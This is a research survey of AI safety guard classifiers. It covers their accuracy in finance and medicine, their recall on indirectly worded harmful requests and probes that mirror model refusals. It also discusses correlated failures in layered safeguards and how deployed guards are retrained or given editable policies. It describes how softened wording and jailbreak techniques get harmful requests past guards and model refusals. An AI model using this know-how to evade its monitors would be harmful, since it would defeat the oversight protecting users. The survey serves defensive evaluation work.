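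Llama Guard 3 scored 74.3 on ExpGuard's finance prompts but only 23.9 on this test. One likely reason is that the test is in Chinese, which is not among the eight languages Llama Guard 3 supports. Another is that many of the violations involve matters such as lending procedures and record-keeping, which are less obviously harmful than fraud.

Qwen3Guard's answer score falls from 73.5 to 19.4 in loose mode, which counts "controversial" content as safe. The guard evidently labeled many of the bad answers "controversial" rather than "unsafe".

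Dou and colleagues also ran the kind of outside test that ExpGuard lacks. Financial experts wrote 100 violating requests by hand, using policy documents from sources that FinGuard hadn't seen. FinGuard's F1 score was 68.4. Since every request was a violation, there could be no false alarms, and precision was 100%. Recall (R) then follows from the F1 formula:

- 2R / (1 + R) = 0.684
- R = 0.52

FinGuard scored 90.2 on requests from its own pipeline but missed almost half of the new ones. After further training based on the new documents, its F1 score rose to 93.6, which corresponds to a recall of 88%. The test had no harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether FinGuard also became more likely to flag legitimate business requests.

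Changing a guard's threshold can sometimes improve its accuracy without retraining. Sadhu and colleagues tested guards on cases from 20 areas of regulation, setting a new threshold for each guard with ten labelled pairs of lawful and unlawful cases. Qwen3Guard's F1 score rose from 15.8 to 80.4 and WildGuard's from 12.4 to 71.5. These guards already scored unlawful cases higher than lawful ones, but most of the unlawful cases fell below the default threshold.

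The guards may have ranked the cases without understanding the regulations. A model that only counted words ranked the same cases almost as well as Qwen3Guard and slightly better than WildGuard. Unlawful cases tend to contain different words from lawful ones, and a guard can use that difference without applying any rule.

AI agents that carry out financial tasks are harder to protect. In *FinVault* (2026), Llama Guard 4 detected 61.1% of attacks on such agents and wrongly flagged 29.9% of legitimate activity. Llama Guard 3 flagged a larger share of legitimate activity (43.9%) than of attacks (37.4%). *FinVault* recommends Llama Guard 4 as the most practical of the guards it tested, but a bank could hardly let it block transactions automatically with that many false alarms.

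### Medicine and biology

Some general guards catch most dangerous requests written in medical language. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) tested four guards on 1,100 dangerous medical requests, many of them in a clinical or professional setting. Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma each caught between 95% and 99% of the requests, while OpenAI's moderation service caught 46.0%.

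These results are very different from ExpGuard's, where ShieldGemma missed 76.1% of harmful medical prompts and Llama Guard 3 missed 39.9%. The studies used different sizes of both guards, but the gap probably has more to do with the kinds of harm tested. Li and colleagues asked about harms such as poisoning, overdoses and drug-assisted assault, which general safety policies usually prohibit. About half of the harmful healthcare items in ExpGuard's dataset concern fraud or unqualified advice. A claim that a guard works "in medicine" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies which medical harms were tested.

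The three open guards also flagged 3.8% to 7.4% of 1,000 harmless questions from a medical licensing exam, while OpenAI's service flagged 0.2%. Most exam questions probably look nothing like a request for help with poisoning, so the false-positive rate could be considerably higher in a hospital, where staff routinely ask about dangerous doses. Llama Guard 3's false alarms included questions about palliative care and sedation in intensive care.

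Blocking a medical request can also remove useful help. Without a guard, Llama 3.1 8B gave an unsafe answer to 1.6% of the dangerous requests, and it usually directed the user towards something safer. Adding Llama Guard 3 cut unsafe answers to 0.1%, but the score for safe and helpful guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. Someone who asks about an overdose may urgently need information about emergency care, so an operator would do better to provide it in place of the blocked answer than to give a bare refusal.

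*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that general guards were largely inadequate against requests to design toxic proteins, and that a small classifier built on a biomedical language model worked much better.

Medical guards need more than better vocabulary, because the same prescription can be safe for one patient and dangerous for another. *MedGuardBench* (2026) tests this with 5,001 scenarios involving 87 common medicines. Guards and medical language models that had no extra training were about as accurate without the patient's details as with them, so they used knowledge of the drugs but took little account of whether a drug suited the patient.

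A guard can detect other errors only by doing a calculation. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a liver disease severity score. To check the score, a guard has to find the patient's test results, apply the correct formula and compare the result with the chatbot's answer.

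## Guards that miss harmful requests when the wording is indirect

A guard trained on a field's vocabulary can still miss a harmful request that implies its purpose instead of stating it. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured how much this matters by calculating recall separately for harmful requests the protected model would refuse and those it would answer. Flagging a request prevents a harmful answer only if the model would otherwise answer it, and every guard had lower recall on those requests.

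Flagging a request that the model refuses can still be useful, since companies such as OpenAI use flags to find accounts to ban. But recall on requests the model answers is a better measure of how much harmful material a guard stops.

### The same request at three levels of directness

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and used three versions of each. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it without any softening. One of the three was the original wording, and a language model wrote the other two.

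That model and a second one checked that all three versions asked for the same thing. Two people reviewed 100 of the sets, and one found the request unchanged in 97% of them and the other in 100%. They usually identified the indirect version (88% and 83% of the time), but they put all three in the intended order only 38% and 33% of the time, where random guessing would give 17%. Comparisons with the indirect version are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the direct and blunt versions.

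Only 14 of the 647 original requests were indirect, so a guard can do very well on these public test sets even if it misses almost all indirect requests.

The protected model was Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. Karne sent it each version of a request eight times and counted that version as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

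Karne graded the answers against the original requests to check whether the softer versions were just milder requests that the model was right to answer. Gemma refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer form. For 297 of these (86%), two automatic graders both found at least one harmful answer. Two people who read a sample of 200 answers rated nearly all of them harmful.

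### Recall on the requests that the model answers

Karne tested four guards that read the text of the request and three that read Gemma's activations. One of the activation guards, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless requests. Karne set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts.

| Guard | Blunt requests flagged | Recall on indirect requests the model refuses | Recall on indirect requests the model answers | AUROC on indirect requests |
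|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 26% | 4% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 55% | 26% | 0.85 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 63% | 47% | 0.96 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 63% | 55% | 0.86 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 67% | 21% | 0.91 |
| Attention probe | 99% | 71% | 22% | 0.92 |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 66% | 24% | 0.83 |

Comparing these guards on blunt requests would put gpt-oss-safeguard last, although it has the best recall on the indirect requests that Gemma answers. Its recall is nearly the same on refused and answered requests, so the title of Karne's paper describes Llama Guard 3 and the probes much better than it describes gpt-oss-safeguard. However, between 17% and 25% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts changed from one run to the next, so Karne used the majority verdict of three runs.

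AUROC, the ranking score in the last column, is the chance that a guard scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose every indirect harmful request scores higher than 95% of harmless requests but lower than the other 5%. The AUROC would be 0.95, but a threshold that flags only the top 1% of harmless requests would be above every harmful request's score, so recall would be zero.

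Lowering the threshold helps some guards a lot. When Karne let the guards flag 10% of harmless prompts, a rate few companies could accept, WildGuard's misses fell from 177 to 39 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly. Llama Guard 3 still missed 272.

Part of the gap between refused and answered requests could arise because Gemma refuses the most serious ones, which the guards also flag most reliably. Karne therefore split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. Taking the four text guards together, recall was higher on refused requests than on answered ones in every category, by a factor of about 1.2 in cybersecurity (which had only 37 requests), 1.3 in fraud and 1.8 in violence and weapons. Requests within a category can still differ in seriousness, but that can't explain why guards flag the same request less often when only its wording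 changes.

### How widely the results apply

Karne repeated the main test of the text guards with Qwen3-32B as the protected model. Qwen3-32B answered 482 of the indirect requests. Even the best guard missed 195 of the 470 requests that the model answered only when the wording was softer. The guards' recall on indirect requests that the model refused was between 1.0 times (gpt-oss-safeguard) and 3.4 times (Llama Guard 3) their recall on those it answered.

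All the test requests were single messages in English. Harmful requests may be harder to catch in other languages, since *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that models' internal signals of harm are weaker in low-resource languages when the test includes harmless look-alikes. The tests also provide little evidence about biological weapons, because the language model refused to reword 29 requests, most of them about biology.

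The biggest limit on using Karne's figures to judge a whole system is that all seven guards checked only the request. Most of the answers were harmful, so an output classifier or an exchange classifier would have had much clearer evidence. The figures show how much an input classifier can miss, but a company that also checks answers might stop many of these exchanges.

### Bluntness as a sign of harm

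According to Karne, the model and the guards both treat blunt wording as evidence of harm. Softer wording makes the model more likely to answer and the guards less likely to flag the request, so they tend to fail on the same requests.

To test this, Karne measured how closely each request's activations in Gemma resembled those of known harmful requests. This harm score is expressed in standard deviations among harmless prompts. For the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly, the score fell by an average of 3.8 units between the blunt version and the softest version that Gemma answered. Latent Guard uses the same score and flags anything above about 2.1. Indirect requests averaged 3.1 if Gemma refused them and 1.2 if it answered them, which explains why Latent Guard missed most of the answered ones. A similar score inside Qwen3Guard also fell, by 2.1 units.

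These readings show only that wording and the harm signal change together. Karne then changed Qwen3Guard's activations directly, a technique called steering, while leaving the text alone. Karne averaged the shift in activations from the indirect to the blunt version over half the requests, and added that shift to indirect requests from the other half:

- new activations = old activations + α · s · e

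Here e is the direction of the average shift, s is its typical size, and α sets the strength. With α = 1, the change is as large as the typical difference between the indirect and blunt versions of a request. The table covers the indirect requests that Gemma answers and shows how many of them Qwen3Guard then flagged.

| Direction added | No change | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From indirect to blunt | 26% | 91% | 100% |
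| The same, with the harm reading's direction removed | 26% | 57% | 85% |
| From indirect to blunt, calculated from harmless requests | 26% | 70% | 96% |
| Random | 26% | 28% | 26% |

The third row is the strongest evidence for Karne's explanation, because a shift learned entirely from harmless text made the guard flag almost everything. The second row is harder to interpret, since a guard may represent harm in several directions and Karne removed only one. Karne also tested only one guard and steered only harmful requests. If the same shift made the guard flag harmless requests, that would show more directly that bluntness alone can trigger a flag.

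### Probes that copy the model's decision

Probes may also miss the harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, because they detect whether the model is about to refuse. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 38 guards on 15 open models. Each guard read the model's activations either at the end of the user's request or just before the reply began. The researchers set each guard to raise as many false alarms as the model's own refusals did, then compared how many reworded harmful prompts the guard and the refusals caught.

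The models' own refusals caught 32% of the harmful requests. Latent Guard caught 23% when it read the end of the request and 44% when it read the point just before the reply. But the later reading closely matched each model's own decision to refuse, and much of its advantage came from requests that got hesitant or partial replies, which the test didn't count as refusals. Guards that were largely independent of this decision did no better than the models' refusals on the full test.

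Mishra and colleagues also give a formula for how much a guard adds at the same false-alarm rate:

- gain = (1 − r) · a − r · m

In this formula, r is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, a is the share of answered prompts that the guard catches, and m is the share of refused prompts that the guard misses. With typical values for the later reading (r = 0.32, a = 0.18 and m = 0.06), the gain is about 10 percentage points. The median gain across the 15 models was 7 points. All of the gain comes from answered prompts, which supports Karne's choice of measure.

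Mishra and colleagues think Karne's explanation fits guards that read the end of the request. They think guards that read the later point miss the same harmful requests as the model because they read its decision. Their count of refusals is weak because it relied on a list of phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Karne's judges read the replies, which is more reliable. Neither study tested a probe like Anthropic's, which reads every layer at every token.

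### Why stacking guards helps less than expected

How much a second safeguard helps depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the first. For two safeguards facing the same inputs, the formula is:

- share that gets past both = p_1 · p_2 + ρ · √(p_1(1 − p_1) · p_2(1 − p_2))

Here p_1 and p_2 are the two guards' failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each guard misses 10% of attacks and the correlation is 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get past both, compared with 1% if the failures were independent.

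Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven guards on the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly, counting a request as flagged if either guard flagged it. With each guard at its own 1% threshold, the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and at that false-alarm rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed only 116.

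When Karne raised the thresholds so that each pair flagged 1% of harmless prompts in total, no pair beat the best single guard. Averaging scores helped only the same two guards, which then missed 133 harmful requests. All seven guards together missed 184.

Shared mistakes explain only part of this. With the higher thresholds, the best pair let 163 requests through. If the two guards' misses had been independent, the pair would have let 149 through, barely fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. So most of the expected benefit was lost to the higher threshold each guard had to use. This calculation understates the overlap because it includes only requests whose softer wording had already got past Gemma, and most of the guards are weak on those. The choice of pair matters, since Anthropic did improve its system by combining a probe and a text classifier that made different mistakes.

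Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied layered safeguards under deliberate attack. They protected Vicuna-7B, an older open model, with seven safeguards, including a guard model, two probes and filters for unusual text. For pairs without the guard model, the correlation between the harmful requests that got past one safeguard and those that got past the other was 0.49 to 0.65. But two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, so a high correlation doesn't show that two safeguards share a weakness. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, and accounting for this removed 71% of the average correlation.

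Karne cites an earlier version of the study as evidence that layers can fail together. In that version, some attacks on different safeguards used the same random choices, which could have made their results look more alike than they were. The newer results still show that the safeguards aren't independent, but they don't show that any pair fails together for reasons specific to that pair.

Testing safeguards separately also made the stack look more effective than it was. Based on separate tests, 47% of attacks should have gotten past the six safeguards other than the guard model, but 57% did when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six together. The guard model alone cut attack success from 74% to 3%. Adding the other six lowered it to 2%, a difference too small to measure reliably, and raised refusals on 100 harmless prompts from 26% to 83%.

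The guard model probably did so well because these attacks added text around the requests without changing their plain wording. Karne's test changed the wording itself. A second type of attack, in which another model rewrote its own prompts, got past the guard model 19% of the time.

### Retraining a guard on different wordings

Karne then tried to fix the problem by retraining Qwen3Guard with 450 of the 647 requests and testing it on the other 197. Gemma answered 105 of those 197 when they were worded indirectly. The table shows recall on these 105, two kinds of false alarm, and average recall on 24 outside test sets. Karne reset the threshold after each retraining so that the guard still flagged 1% of ordinary prompts.

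| Training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | Indirect harmless requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged | Recall on outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| The same, plus harmless look-alikes | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
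| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless look-alikes | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, with extra alarming-word examples and a limit on score changes | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training the guard on more harmful examples in their original wording raised recall from 24% to 42%. Training on all three wordings raised it to 98%, but the guard then flagged 16.1% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Only the harmful requests in its new training data had deliberately indirect versions, so the guard had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm.

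Karne next added three wordings of ordinary harmless requests. False alarms on indirect wording fell to 1.1%, and recall stayed at 89%. The training and test versions of Karne's own requests came from the same process, so the improvement on outside tests, from 44% to 55%, is a better guide to how the guard would do elsewhere.

The retrained guard still flagged 9.4% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as a programming question about "killing" a process. The usual remedy is to train on harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, so Karne added 1,350 from OR-Bench, a public test set. This barely reduced the false alarms and eliminated all of the improvement on outside tests. When Karne added the same examples to the training data of the guard trained only on original wordings, its recall on answered indirect requests fell to 4%.

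The look-alikes made the guard worse because they were mostly indirect requests about sensitive subjects, all labelled safe. The guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety, even when the request was harmful. The three wordings of harmful requests protected against this error on Karne's own test, but recall on harmful requests that used persuasive arguments still fell from 36% to 4%.

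A better remedy was to add alarming words to harmless requests at all three levels of directness. Karne also penalised the guard when its scores on harmless text moved far from their original values. This roughly halved false alarms caused by alarming words, to 4.8%, but recall on persuasive requests fell from 36% to 23%.

Ordinary harmless examples were still necessary. When Karne replaced them all with harmless examples that contained alarming words, the guard gave very high scores to between 7% and 11% of ordinary prompts. The threshold had to rise to compensate, and recall fell to 40%.

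Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern. Its recall rose from 5% to 99% with three wordings of the harmful requests, but false alarms on indirect harmless requests reached 38%. Adding three wordings of harmless requests cut these false alarms to 1.3% and lowered recall to 91%.

### Other shortcuts in training data

These failures are examples of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but has no necessary connection to the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that a model's decisions may depend entirely on such a feature. A guard can learn a writing style as a shortcut if that style appears under only one label. Adding data helps only if it breaks the link between style and label, so developers need both harmful and harmless examples of each style.

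Guards can also miss harmful answers because of their wording. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that WildGuard's training data contained 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled harmless, and no replies that combined a refusal with harmful material. When the team added refusal phrases to harmful answers, WildGuard changed its verdict to harmless on up to 37.7% of them, more than half of those it had originally caught. Adding unrelated sentences changed the verdict on only 0.7%. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe answers changed their verdicts about 5% of the time when refusal phrases were added, roughly as often as with unrelated sentences.

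Classifiers can also use single words as shortcuts. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that some probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed telling words. A probe with no useful information would score about 0.5, so these probes usually ranked harmful prompts as safer than harmless ones. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that training has to strengthen the features that do indicate harm as well as reduce a guard's reliance on keywords.

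*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes a guard whose training data pairs every harmful subcategory with a harmless one on the same topic and with similar vocabulary. The data also includes both harmful and harmless examples in each of 46 languages. The smaller version of the guard averaged an F1 score of 90.9 on seven public test sets. Two of these, HarmBench and Aegis 2.0, are among the three sources of Karne's original requests, which were mostly direct, so a high score on those two sets is weak evidence that the guard can handle indirect requests.

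Another approach is to train a guard to give the same score to different wordings of one text. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, did this with chatbot answers and cut the variation in six guards' scores by about 58%. Using the average of the different scores as the training target made guards too ready to call answers safe. The benefit carried over unevenly to unfamiliar styles. For example, after training, the larger Llama Guard 3 changed its verdict on 37% of the answers it had confidently rated unsafe, down from 58%, but on 10.0% of those it had confidently rated safe, up from 6.5%.

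## Extending a guard after it has been deployed

Karne knew in advance which wordings the guard missed. A company with a guard already screening customers' traffic must first find the gap, then close it without losing existing coverage. It can retrain the guard on new examples, or it can use a guard that takes a written policy as input with each message and edit the policy.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested quick retraining after a new attack. It fine-tuned a guard on machine-written variants of one example per attack technique, which cut the success rate of those techniques more than 240-fold and that of unseen variants more than 15-fold.

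*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial guard that the Chinese security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026 and updated six times for threats seen between April and June. Two members of the team work at Sangfor, and Ming did the research as an intern there, so the team is testing its own product.

The guard is a version of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fine-tuned on about 200,000 Chinese and English records. Three of the updates dealt with unfamiliar jailbreak techniques. The other three dealt with kinds of harm that the training data lacked: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling. Sangfor's list of harms follows local content rules, so a guard made elsewhere may not be designed to flag some of them. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.9 out of 100 on the territorial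 claims, probably because its policy doesn't cover them.

### How Sangfor updates its guard

Sangfor's staff learn about new techniques from customers, their own red teaming, research papers and security forums. New kinds of harm are harder to notice because the text looks ordinary. Staff find out about them mainly from customers, such as a bank that sees gambling requests getting through.

Software also searches live traffic for conversations unlike anything in the training data. It converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the ten most similar training examples, and calculates:

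- novelty = the average of (1 − similarity) over those ten examples

A conversation scores 0.1 if the ten examples each have a similarity of 0.9 to it, and 0.5 if they each have a similarity of 0.5. The software keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples score when compared with one another. It then groups similar conversations and alerts staff once a group reaches 30 conversations. Staff decide whether the group reflects a new harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise.

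Once staff confirm a threat, they supply a description and at least 30 examples. Three large language models use these to write roughly 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. For a new technique, the models apply its style to plain requests that Sangfor has already labelled, both harmful and harmless. For a new kind of harm, every harmless example is on the same topic as the harmful ones, such as a question about how banks can detect illegal money flows. Without these harmless examples, a guard can learn to treat a style or topic as a sign of harm, as Karne's retraining experiment showed.

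After automatic checks of the labels, the current guard classifies each new example eight times. An example counts as hard if the guard gets it wrong even once or has an average confidence of 80% or less. Sangfor keeps all the hard examples and a smaller number of easy ones. For gambling, it kept 2,080 hard examples and 660 easy ones.

This selection mainly saves training time. On gambling, the guard scored 98.6 with the selected examples and 97.3 with all 4,000, and on the technique in update 5 the two scores were almost identical. Dropping all the easy examples lowered scores by eight or nine points.

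To keep the guard from forgetting earlier threats, Sangfor starts again from the original Qwen3 model each time and trains it on all the data it has kept so far. The new version's F1 score determines what happens next:

- If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new examples.
- If it scores at least 95 and loses no more than five points on any earlier threat, Sangfor releases it.
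- Otherwise, it gets a corrective round of reinforcement learning, which penalises missed harm more than false alarms, and the system tests it again.

After a second failure, staff take over. Updates 1 and 5 needed the corrective round.

### Detection before and after each update

The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on Sangfor's test for each threat.

| Update | Threat | Original guard | Just before the update | Just after | After all six updates |
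|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfamiliar technique | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| 2 | False territorial claims | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 3 | Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| 4 | Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| 5 | Unfamiliar technique | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| 6 | Unfamiliar technique | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

No update lowered the score on an earlier threat by more than 0.8 points. The average score on six public tests of general safety rose from 85.3 to 86.8. The score on one of them, OpenAI's moderation set, fell by four points after the gambling update but had mostly recovered by the end.

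There is much less evidence on false alarms, because Ming and colleagues give false-positive rates for only two threats. On gambling, recall rose from 42.6% with the original guard to 98.9%, and the false-positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. On the technique in update 5, recall hardly changed (97.4% to 97.7%), but the false-positive rate fell from 66.9% to 1.7%. The original guard had been blocking most harmless requests in that style, and the update mainly corrected this. Ming and colleagues give no false-positive rate for ordinary traffic, so we can't tell whether customers now see more or fewer wrongly blocked requests.

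The scores just after each update are also high partly because Sangfor released only versions that scored at least 95, apparently on the same test sets.

A better check uses attacks that the team reproduced or collected from published research on the three techniques. These sets contain only harmful requests, so recall can be calculated from the F1 score, as it was for FinGuard's hand-written requests. Between the original guard and the final version, recall rose from 60% to 89% for the technique in update 1, from 70% to 94% for the one in update 5, and from 56% to 86% for the one in update 6. The final version still missed about one in seven attacks using the last technique.

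In update 5, the corrective round raised the guard's score on every threat it had already learned, but lowered its score on the technique in update 6, which it had not yet learned, from 73.2 to 68.7.

### Speed and the threats that remain

A typical update takes about 16 hours: two for staff to confirm the threat and prepare the examples, five to generate training data, three to check it, and six to train on eight graphics processors. The corrective round adds about eight hours. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours per threat and handled at most three or four threats a month. With the new system, Sangfor dealt with 14 of 15 threats in two months.

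The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages, so their examples were poor and the guard failed twice. The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it can't yet learn from attacks that develop over a long conversation.

Sangfor deliberately has a person confirm each threat. Without that step, an attacker could try to corrupt the guard by sending it misleading traffic to learn from.

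Detecting a threat can be harder than retraining the guard to handle it. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains itself when a prompt looks unusual. Its detector never flagged the false territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice as unusual, so AdaptiveGuard didn't retrain on them and scored only 18.8 on the first and 70.1 on the second.

### Guards that read a policy at run time

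An operator can change gpt-oss-safeguard's rules without new training examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the guard receives the policy with each message, reasons through the rules in writing, then gives a verdict. If an operator adds a rule about gambling, the guard can apply it to the next message.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and four to six short borderline examples. The guard can handle policies of around 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggest that 400 to 600 tokens works best. OpenAI also found that giving the guard several policies at once causes small but meaningful losses in accuracy, so an operator who keeps adding subjects this way should expect it to become less accurate.

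Writing the policy takes expertise too. According to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. The company published ready-made policies for six risks to teenagers as a starting point for developers.

### What tests show about new rules and categories

Giving a guard a policy does little if the guard hasn't learned to use one. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AdaGuard* on records of AI agents' actions, using policies of up to 100 rules. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 26.2% of violations, while DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained to follow policies, caught 73.0%.

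The team then trained its own guard, AdaGuard, starting from Qwen3Guard. Some of its training examples keep the agent's actions the same but change the policy so that the correct verdict changes. The 4-billion-parameter version reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 59.0% for Qwen3Guard at the same size. On DynaBench, a test from DynaGuard's makers, AdaGuard scored 71.8%, slightly below the same-sized DynaGuard's 74.2%.

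The ability to follow policies therefore has its own coverage gaps. In *UniGuard*, adding policies from one benchmark's training data raised the guard's score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3 but barely helped on two others.

*SafePyramid* shows which kinds of policy are hard for guards to apply. It tests whether a guard can name every rule that a conversation breaks, at three levels of difficulty. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model found exactly the right set of rules.

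| Policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 38.6 | 54.0 |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 2.0 | 35.3 |
| Similar rules expressed through invented concepts | 0.2 | 12.9 |

This is much harder than deciding whether to block something, because a typical conversation breaks about six rules. Still, the drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is a reason for caution about fixing false alarms by adding exceptions to a policy. Checking one rule at a time helped most with these policies, raising the score from 2.0% to 42.3%, so the guard's main difficulty there was combining the rules.

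Adding a new category to a guard is easier if the underlying model's training already covered the subject. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) had language models argue over whether content broke a policy, and another model decided. The researchers replaced the safety policy with one on Wikipedia vandalism, and the system classified 90 of 100 edits correctly without retraining. Half the edits were vandalism, so guessing would get about 50 right. But the models' training data probably included a lot about Wikipedia's rules, so the result may not carry over to a specialised field.

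Model size also affects how well a guard handles new rules. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that newly introduced rules were among the cases where its 2-billion-parameter guard lagged furthest behind the 8-billion one. Image guards can struggle with new categories too. *SafeVision* (2025) tested eight that were missing from its own guard's training data, including gambling, and gave each guard a written policy and four examples. SafeVision's guard did about as well as general-purpose models, while two other specialised guards followed the policies poorly.

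### Describing techniques instead of subjects

Instructions can also describe how people attack a model. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sorted known jailbreak techniques into seven families and tested whether this taxonomy helped GPT-5 recognise attacks. They used 91 successful attacks, mostly in Italian, from an exercise in which students tried to jailbreak an Italian language model.

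GPT-5 detected 65.9% of the attacks without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it, gaining 13 detections and losing two. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But the test included no harmless conversations, so the taxonomy may just have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation. GPT-5 missed 18 attacks, about a fifth of the total, both with and without the taxonomy's description of the techniques.

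### Choosing between retraining and a new policy

Changing a policy is faster than retraining, but the difference is smaller than it used to be. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours is short enough for many threats, and an operator would also need time to test a new rule. Editing a policy has a clearer advantage when a customer wants its own rules or when there are too few examples for training.

Retraining also takes a lot of resources upfront, but a small guard can then classify messages with little compute. A guard that reasons through a policy uses more compute on every message. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16% of total compute in some of its launches. Newer designs may reduce this overhead. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that first picks the relevant part of an editable policy and then classifies the content. It took 58 milliseconds on average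 and reached 93.7% accuracy on 7,033 cases.

Retraining a guard can change its verdicts on any subject, so Sangfor retests it on earlier threats. Anthropic's retrained classifier for Fable 5, for example, flagged more harmless coding requests. Editing the policy leaves the model unchanged and is easy to reverse, but a new rule can still interfere with existing rules.

The best way to extend a guard may depend on why it misses something. When Sangfor's team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the original data, it scored 20.3 on false territorial claims, no better than the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The larger model had probably learned more geography, but it hadn't been trained to flag such claims. A written rule might fix this. A rule would help less with dangerous safety advice if the guard lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or with an attack in a language the guard handles poorly.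 Retraining can supply some of that knowledge, but only if the examples are written by people or models that have it.

No direct comparison settles the question. Sangfor's team ran the competing guards with their official prompts, so those guards presumably had no rules for the new threats. The team has published its test sets, so others could give gpt-oss-safeguard a short policy on gambling and compare the results.

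OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. In a cascade like OpenAI's, a new rule has no effect on messages that the first stage doesn't pass on, so a company adding an entirely new subject may still have to retrain the first stage.
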